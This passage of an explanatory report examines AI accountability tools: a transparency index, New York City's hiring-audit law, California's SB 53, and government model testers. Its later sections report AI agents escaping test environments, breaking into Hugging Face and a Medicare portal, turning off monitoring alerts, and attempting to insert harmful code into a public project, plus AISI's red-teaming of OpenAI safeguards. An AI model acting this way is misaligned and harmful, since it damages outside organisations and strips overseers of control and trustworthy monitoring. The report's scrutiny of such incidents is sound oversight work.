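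But the researchers had also rewritten most of the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the other 36 came from revising, splitting or merging old ones. Several became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few became easier. For example, companies had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them.

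The companies and the method changed too. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney joined in 2025 and got the lowest scores, 14 each. The newcomers do not explain the whole decline, since the six returning companies that Wan and colleagues list as having fallen lost 15.5 points on average. Mistral lost 37 points, but it submitted a report in 2024 and not in 2025, so it missed an easy opportunity to publish new facts. Meta submitted reports in both years and still lost 29 points.

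These figures suggest that some companies became less open, but they cannot show how much of the 17-point fall was due to the new criteria. Measuring this would require scoring the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators as well. Statisticians do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index, using a period in which they have prices for both baskets. The 2023 edition included promises to track change over time and to update the indicators, but updating them without such an overlap makes changes harder to track. The December 2025 edition is the newest on the index's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so there is no later score to show whether the fall continued under the new criteria.

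Each point counts equally, however hard it is to earn. All 13 companies got points for publishing terms of use and a list of changes to their model, which most businesses would publish anyway. None got the point for measuring the overlap between their training data and the test questions, which outsiders need to know to judge contamination. Scores vary widely between subjects, as shown by the share of points that four companies earned in each.

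| Subject | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | 100% | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| Computing power | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Rules for users | 80% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

xAI earned most of the points for its rules for users and none for risks or safeguards. A reader who cares mainly about safety would do better to look at those rows than at the total, because only ten of the 100 indicators cover them. OpenAI and Anthropic matched IBM on safeguards, yet IBM scored 95 overall, the highest in the index's history, and they were in the middle of the table.

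IBM may also have had less to lose by being open. It put the total cost of its model at $10 million, far below the likely cost of a frontier model, so it probably gave away fewer commercial secrets. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored between the best and worst companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, they have little reason to go beyond the points that are easy to earn.

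Companies also earn points on the index for publishing an answer, whether or not the answer is good or outsiders can confirm it. A developer can earn a point by describing weak safeguards. In 2025 it could even earn one by explaining that a supplier held the information or that a contract prevented disclosure, which gave outsiders a useful lead but not the information itself.

Still, the index seems to have led companies to disclose more. In 2024 they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concludes that the index, along with other interventions, helped improve transparency. Its effect is hard to separate from theirs, but much of the new information appeared in reports that companies wrote specifically for the index.

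### What outsiders could check

Outsiders found many of the faults in these metrics because they could examine the evidence. Singh and colleagues studied about two million Chatbot Arena contests, mostly from data that LMArena had published. LMArena could then challenge particular figures, and readers could compare the two accounts. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public, and it could test its objection to ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize had published 25 sample games. A company's private safety test might have similar faults that outsiders could not find.

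However, finding the faults took a long time. Developers had reported SWE-bench Verified scores for about 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. The people who found the faults also tended to have a stake in the result. Cohere wanted fairer treatment on a leaderboard, and OpenAI wanted a harness that suited its models. These interests gave them a reason to look closely, but perhaps less reason to investigate faults that helped them. The capability index used to measure progress at Anthropic combines many benchmarks, which can dilute an error in one of them but not a problem that most of them share, such as contamination.

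AI agents may make this kind of checking take less work. When Wan and colleagues used one to search for companies' disclosures, it found information their team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed information the team had found on an average of 8. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts still had to check its work.

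## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

The Foundation Model Transparency Index depends on companies choosing to publish, but New York City requires it of employers who use certain hiring software. Local Law 144, which the City Council enacted in 2021, bars them from using the software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the results are public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law a first in the United States. Few employers have published audits, and the city's definition of the law's scope makes it hard to tell how many were required to.

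### What employers must do

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or rank people, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. A program that ranks CVs could qualify.

DCWP published two drafts of the detailed rules and held a hearing on each, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The final version defines "substantially assists" narrowly. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, software meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

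Suppose an employer judges applicants on a software score, an interview and their work experience. The law covers the software if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if all three count equally. The research institute Data & Society had objected to a draft of this definition. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* pointed out that employers mostly use such tools to pick a pool of candidates, and that people then make the final decision.

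An employer using a covered tool must have had it independently audited within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial stake in either. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and the law does not provide for random re-checks.

The employer must then post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) also requires the employer to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, though the employer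 need not offer one. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

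American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, DCWP's guidance confirms that employers do not have to act on the result.

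Other laws may still penalise the employer. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to state that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the intent. State courts had largely taken this view already. An employer whose tool has a discriminatory effect needs evidence that the tool is relevant to the job and that a less discriminatory method would not work. Publishing a low ratio could therefore help a rejected applicant sue, which gives the company a reason to avoid publishing one.

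The ratio is also a crude measure. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1, and a low ratio may partly reflect differences in relevant experience. In small groups, the ratio can depend on one or two people. If a tool selects half of all men and four of ten Asian women, the ratio for Asian women is 0.8. Selecting one more of these women would raise it to 1, and selecting one fewer would lower it to 0.6.

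Employers can also share an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own data, but the published ratio is calculated from the combined data. In this invented example, one employer's results are much worse than the others'.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
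| All other employers in the pool | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled audit | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

The first employer can lawfully post the pooled ratio of 0.94. Pooling has a legitimate purpose, because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, but that employer's applicants learn almost nothing from the pooled ratio about how the tool works there. The city could have kept the benefit of pooling by requiring large employers to publish their own ratio alongside the pooled one.

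### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues at Cornell University and elsewhere had 155 students check 391 employers' websites for audits and notices soon after enforcement began. The students found audits from only 18 employers and notices from 13. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) also reports the audit figure.

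The other 373 employers may have had lawful reasons to post nothing. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have concluded that theirs carried too little weight for the law to apply. Employers make that judgement themselves and do not have to report it. On the study's data, the compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 employers had covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 did. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". The missing notices are just as hard to interpret, because employers may send them by post or email instead.

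When an employer publishes no bias audit, job applicants cannot infer that the result was bad either, because they do not know whether the employer uses a tool the law covers.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The audited tools may have been that fair, but the ratios are weak evidence about hiring software in general, because an employer that expected a bad result could give the software less weight, or decide that the law had never applied, and publish nothing. Audits of frontier AI models would be weak evidence for the same reason if a developer could decide in private whether its model was covered.

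The gap had not closed a year later. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker had recorded audits from 25 companies, two of which had since taken them down. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who investigates hiring software, said many employers avoided the law by citing some human involvement in their decisions. The rules do not exempt a tool merely because a person is involved, but outsiders cannot see how much weight that person gives to the tool's score.

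### Auditors without shared methods

Lara Groves and colleagues based *Auditing Work* (2024) on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors who build the tools. They disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and firms calling themselves auditors offered quite different services. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit system, partly because industry lobbying had narrowed its definition of a covered tool. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but they help explain why two published audits may not be comparable.

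*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study, finds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out certain periods of past data if the summary discloses the omission.

That choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men all year, but selects 30% of women until the vendor updates it in July and 45% afterwards. If equal numbers of women apply before and after the update, the ratio for the full year is 0.75. An auditor who uses only the later months would report 0.9. The later figure may be a better guide to the current software, but the full-year figure better describes what happened to the women who applied. A reader who sees only one figure cannot tell how much the choice mattered.

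Algorithm auditors elsewhere have similar problems. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites Groves and colleagues on problems with access and legitimacy, and adds that auditors are often unsure which measure of fairness suits a case.

### Two counts from the same companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

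In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that sells such audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same counts.

DCWP seems to have missed problems because it did not follow its own procedures. The Comptroller's staff found that DCWP had judged possible violations without using its formal investigation workbook or asking the city's technology office for help, as it could have done. However, the 17 violations were only potential, one company may account for several, and DCWP declined to investigate them all fully.

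The 32 companies had also published something to inspect. Neither count covers employers that posted nothing, and DCWP mostly waited for complaints before looking at those employers. To complain, a rejected applicant has to suspect that software was involved, know that the law might cover it, notice that the audit is missing and find the right agency. DCWP told Columbia News Service in 2024 that it had received no complaints about the law.

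Applicants could struggle to file a complaint. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer they were reporting.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first statement may be true, but an agency that rarely searches will find little evidence even if non-compliance is widespread. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to track complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The second refusal matters more, because employers that publish nothing have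 little to fear from an agency that waits for complaints. The regulator in Gujarat, by contrast, found the worst polluters by choosing its own targets.

### What a first law can build

Supporters can reply that a first law has to create the auditors and the evidence that later laws depend on. In the comments collected on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, Mike Fetzer praised the city for being at the forefront and asked it to adopt standard definitions. Firms now sell these audits, and one of them, Eticas, collected published audits and built software to automate the calculations. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes problems Eticas had with the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio, so that other cities can write better laws.

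The public record has also been useful to people outside the industry. DCWP took its list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, whose researchers could find the audits because they were on public websites. The Comptroller's staff could then challenge DCWP's conclusions. If employers had sent their audits to the city in confidence, fewer people would have been able to notice the agency's mistakes.

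The law may also have had effects that a count of audits misses. Columbia News Service reported that the law had made some employers wary of hiring tools. An employer that dropped biased software because of the law would look the same in the Cornell study as one that ignored the law.

These benefits are real, but they support an improved version of the law more than the current one. The public record of audits is small and probably skewed toward favorable results, and an employer can remove an audit six months after it last uses the tool. A permanent city register would keep those audits available, much as append-only logs preserve records of web certificates. The city could also require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement there saying whether the law applies and why. Failing to file would then be a violation that anyone could spot, and DCWP could check the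 reasons given.

### Enforcement in 2026

The city strengthened its enforcement agency in 2026 without making these changes. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450 and to create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That could ease the shortage of money and expertise that DCWP had blamed for its passive approach. In November the law firm still described Local Law 144's original duties, and its passage on the law mentioned no case against an employer.

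On 1 October, DCWP and two other city agencies declared that a company cannot excuse breaking the law by saying it relied on an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The statement addresses employers that blame their software for a bad decision, but employers avoid Local Law 144 by arguing the opposite, that the software had little influence and a person decided.

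DCWP's $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash in September may be a more useful precedent. It lets delivery workers send details of their trips directly to the agency's new division, which will look for violations in the data. Job applicants could not do the same because they seldom know how an employer used a score, so DCWP would have to get the records from employers or software vendors.

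New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois's human rights law is more direct. Since January 2026, it has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), so an employer there cannot comply merely by publishing a bad result.

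## California's disclosure law and the incidents of 2026

An employer in New York City can decide in private that the bias audit law does not cover its software. AI developers have less discretion over whether they are covered by California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to companies above set levels of computing power and revenue. The law took effect in January 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computer systems, and the public learned little about it through the law.

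### What the law requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the statute's text, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only the developer knows exactly how much computing power it used. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions and consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered.

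| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | Anyone |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | By the model's release | Anyone |
| Summarise risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | State officials |
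| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

The framework has to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

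A large developer must summarise its risk assessments in its report on a new model and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law does not require outside evaluation, so a company can lawfully report that there was none.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the removed information was dangerous or only embarrassing. These terms are stricter than those of a redaction right in an evaluator's contract.

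The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the developer may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The protection does not cover reports to journalists, and engineers in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

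Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only large developers are liable for them. The maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine against a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, without having to show that the failure hurt anyone. Before the law, a company that skipped a test it had promised to run risked criticism and perhaps a claim under general consumer law.

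The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each company decide what to promise. Suppose one developer promises outside evaluators 20 business days with each model, and another promises them time "as appropriate". If both allow four days, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so the more precise company takes the greater legal risk. Groups that grade safety policies can give the vaguer company a lower grade, but they can't fine it.

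OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its SB 53 framework, contains promises of both kinds. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a promise it would keep even if it consulted no one. It also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had released a model above that level.

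OpenAI promises to record material updates to its framework, and the reasons for them, in a changelog published within 30 days. Outsiders who have kept the old version can check this by looking for an entry that explains each difference, though people may disagree about whether a change is material. The main weakness is the delay. The statute sets the same 30-day limit, which seems to let a company weaken a rule, release a model under the new version and tell the public up to a month later.

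OpenAI states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default," meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. Outsiders cannot check this because they would need to inspect the network settings and the records of what the models did, and SB 53 gives no outside verifier that access. The public learned that agents could get out of one of OpenAI's test environments because the agents attacked another company.

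Even with full access, an investigator might struggle to prove that the attack broke this promise. The words "restricted" and "by default" allow some connections and exceptions. OpenAI lists the measure under insider threats, among its protections for unreleased models, so it could argue that the promise is about theft by staff. OpenAI also applies the framework only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

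### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public dispute over a company's framework came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its existing safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required safeguards against a High-risk model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

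OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the policy's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

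The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both its policy and its report on the model, so the group could compare them. The published documents could not settle what the policy meant, and the ambiguity helped OpenAI, which had written the policy. The group also could not sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

OpenAI's use of two separate documents may make similar complaints harder. OpenAI says it will use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore not be enforceable as part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework, although the ban on misleading statements could still apply.

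### Who knew about the incidents, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database, according to City & State PA (2026). OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day.

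Earlier, on 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says that California's later complaint refers to non-public data from Australian government websites.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
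|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of it | By 20 July | August |
| OpenAI disclosed it | 21 July | 10 September |
| Time from first access to disclosure | 10 days | 84 days |
| Time from OpenAI's discovery to disclosure | About a day | 10 to 40 days |

OpenAI quickly disclosed the Hugging Face attack once it knew its agents were responsible. Disclosure took longer in the Medicare case mostly because OpenAI hadn't noticed the access. If it had discovered the June access within a day or two, it would have known, about three weeks before the July attack, that its agents could get into outside systems.

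### Whether the incidents were reportable

California's 15-day deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", and the statute defines four kinds.

| Kind of incident | Hugging Face and Medicare |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No known harm close to the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion |
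| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable for Hugging Face, less likely for Medicare |

The fourth kind excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. OpenAI designed the July test to measure hacking rather than deception, so this exclusion may not apply. It is less clear whether the agents deceived anyone at OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the attack evidence that agents can now "work around technical controls" and collaborate through unapproved channels. But an agent can get around a control by exploiting a software flaw, without misleading its developer. The Hugging Face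 attack looks like what the legislature was worried about, but a lawyer could plausibly argue that it was not reportable. The known facts about the Medicare access give even less reason to think the law covered it.

If both incidents counted, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report the Hugging Face attack. It announced the attack two weeks earlier, on 21 July, but a public announcement is not a report to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports. A first report of the Medicare incident on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after 26 August.

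The reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can lawfully report an incident long after it happens. The company's framework must describe how it identifies incidents, but the law sets no minimum standard of monitoring. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The law has the same flaw as a rule that requires companies to publish test results but does not require them to test.

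The agents themselves can also cause monitoring to fail. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during testing, or on instructions telling the models how to behave. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. This is closer than either break-in to the fourth kind of incident, which is also the kind a developer is most likely to miss.

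Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported any of these events to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired flaw, but a weaker one for withholding the company's name and the date after the repair. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the reports, but only in anonymised and combined form.

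Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to build evidence for future regulation through "structured transparency". In 2026 the public evidence came largely from other sources. Hugging Face reported the attack on its own systems, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies disclosed some other escapes only after independent researchers had found them. The public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

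On 16 September OpenAI published its own policy for disclosing such incidents, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The policy is broader than the duty in SB 53, but California cannot fine OpenAI under that law simply for failing to follow the policy, unless the company makes it part of its SB 53 framework.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August. The coalition said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards (the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), although the attack had happened during testing. In early October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, revealed that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*).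 He sued the company on 16 November, in the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws in its caption. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The other is public nuisance law, which concerns conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet connection at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value.

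Neither claim depends on whether the break-ins were "critical safety incidents". The first also shows that a public promise can have legal force even if it isn't in a safety framework, because the state is using OpenAI's general assurances about monitoring and isolated test environments as evidence that the company misled people.

California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and says the company recently admitted this to the attorney general's office. According to NPR, the state said the number was higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers had found. Bonta told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. The complaint's wording is broader, and IBTimes UK points out that the figure comes from the company and does not mean that anyone has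 confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Some of the 80 may have been serious and others trivial, but outsiders cannot tell without a description of each one.

The state says it could not get those descriptions either. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. It also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

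OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they should not have, but this does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

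No court has ruled on any of these claims. California is seeking court orders that would require OpenAI to test its models safely and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, along with penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people who received a misleading statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order that changed how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

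The suit may also make other AI companies less candid. California relied partly on OpenAI's own published reports, including the one about agents turning off monitoring, so other developers might conclude that it is safer to publish less. The state would answer that OpenAI disclosed too little and too late, and that its earlier assurances were misleading. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by lowering penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and in full, while keeping the higher ones for concealment. SB 53 already lets penalties vary with the severity of the violation, but it does not promise a reduction for companies that come forward.

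## Government evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute and the European Commission

California's attorney general says his subpoenas to OpenAI produced very little. Some governments instead employ their own staff to test models. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, do so with the companies' consent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026. All three keep much of this work confidential.

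### The case for a confidential overseer

Some tests need knowledge that governments keep secret. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, an evaluator has to know which of the model's answers are right, and a set of questions with correct answers would be useful to an attacker. The risk of a leak grows with the number of groups that hold the set. If each holder independently had a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak among ten holders would be 18%.

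A state can also try to keep its tests secret from the company. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can order a company to switch off logging that would record what Commission testers do. Epoch AI, by contrast, had to send its reserved mathematics problems to OpenAI and trust the company not to keep them.

A regulator with legal powers depends less on developers' goodwill than a private evaluator does. It can also compare several companies' internal systems and choose where to inspect more closely, as Gujarat's pollution inspectors did.

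Finally, elected politicians can question a public body, change its remit or cut its budget, whereas a private evaluator answers to its board and funders. A legislature could examine secret evidence in closed session, so an overseer that tells the public little could still be accountable to the legislature. Together, these advantages make a strong case for a body that has all of them, but AISI and CAISI lack one of the most important.

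| | AISI | CAISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement | Can order it |
| Fines | No | No | Yes |
| Power to restrict a model's sale | No | No | Yes |

### What companies show AISI and CAISI

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it a right to access models. CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ministers and officials can set the two bodies' priorities, but each developer decides whether to give them access to a model and whether to release it after testing.

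Voluntary access can still be extensive. Between May and August 2025, AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI says it gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some of their usual restrictions removed, its internal rules on misuse, and the written reasoning of the models used to detect misuse. It also turned off the account bans that would have stopped a real attacker.

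The AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week. AISI looked for ways around the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again. This work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

This was much more access than most evaluators had, since they could use only what an ordinary customer could. But the public account comes from OpenAI, which gives examples of the repairs but not the reports behind them, so readers cannot tell how serious the remaining weaknesses were. The relationship also did not guarantee AISI a proper test of the final safeguards in GPT-5.5 the following year.

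CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that confidentiality is most useful before a flaw is fixed. CAISI studied an early version, then attacked the version customers were already using and found two flaws. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. Earlier publication would have endangered users, but once the flaws were fixed, other developers could learn from the published details.

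### AISI reports its own failure

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its own tests. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models on two simulated computer networks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 such actions, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, and one of the project's maintainers rejected it. In its *Incident Report*, AISI said it found no resulting harm.

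AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from their test environment. It did this, and disabled the developers' safeguards against hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

AISI admitted several mistakes. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring the exercise as it ran, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to conclude it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to succeed legitimately.

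The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026), and both organisations had published accounts by the next day.

In its post, AISI is unusually candid about its own failure, and the post is a good example of what outsiders can learn from a published government evaluation. AISI also released a longer technical report covering all 19 actions.

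| AISI's claim | What a reader of the post can check | What a full check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | The totals add up, and OpenAI describes the two actions by its model | Complete records of all the runs |
| Two models were responsible | AISI names both and says how often it ran each | The names and run counts of the other five |
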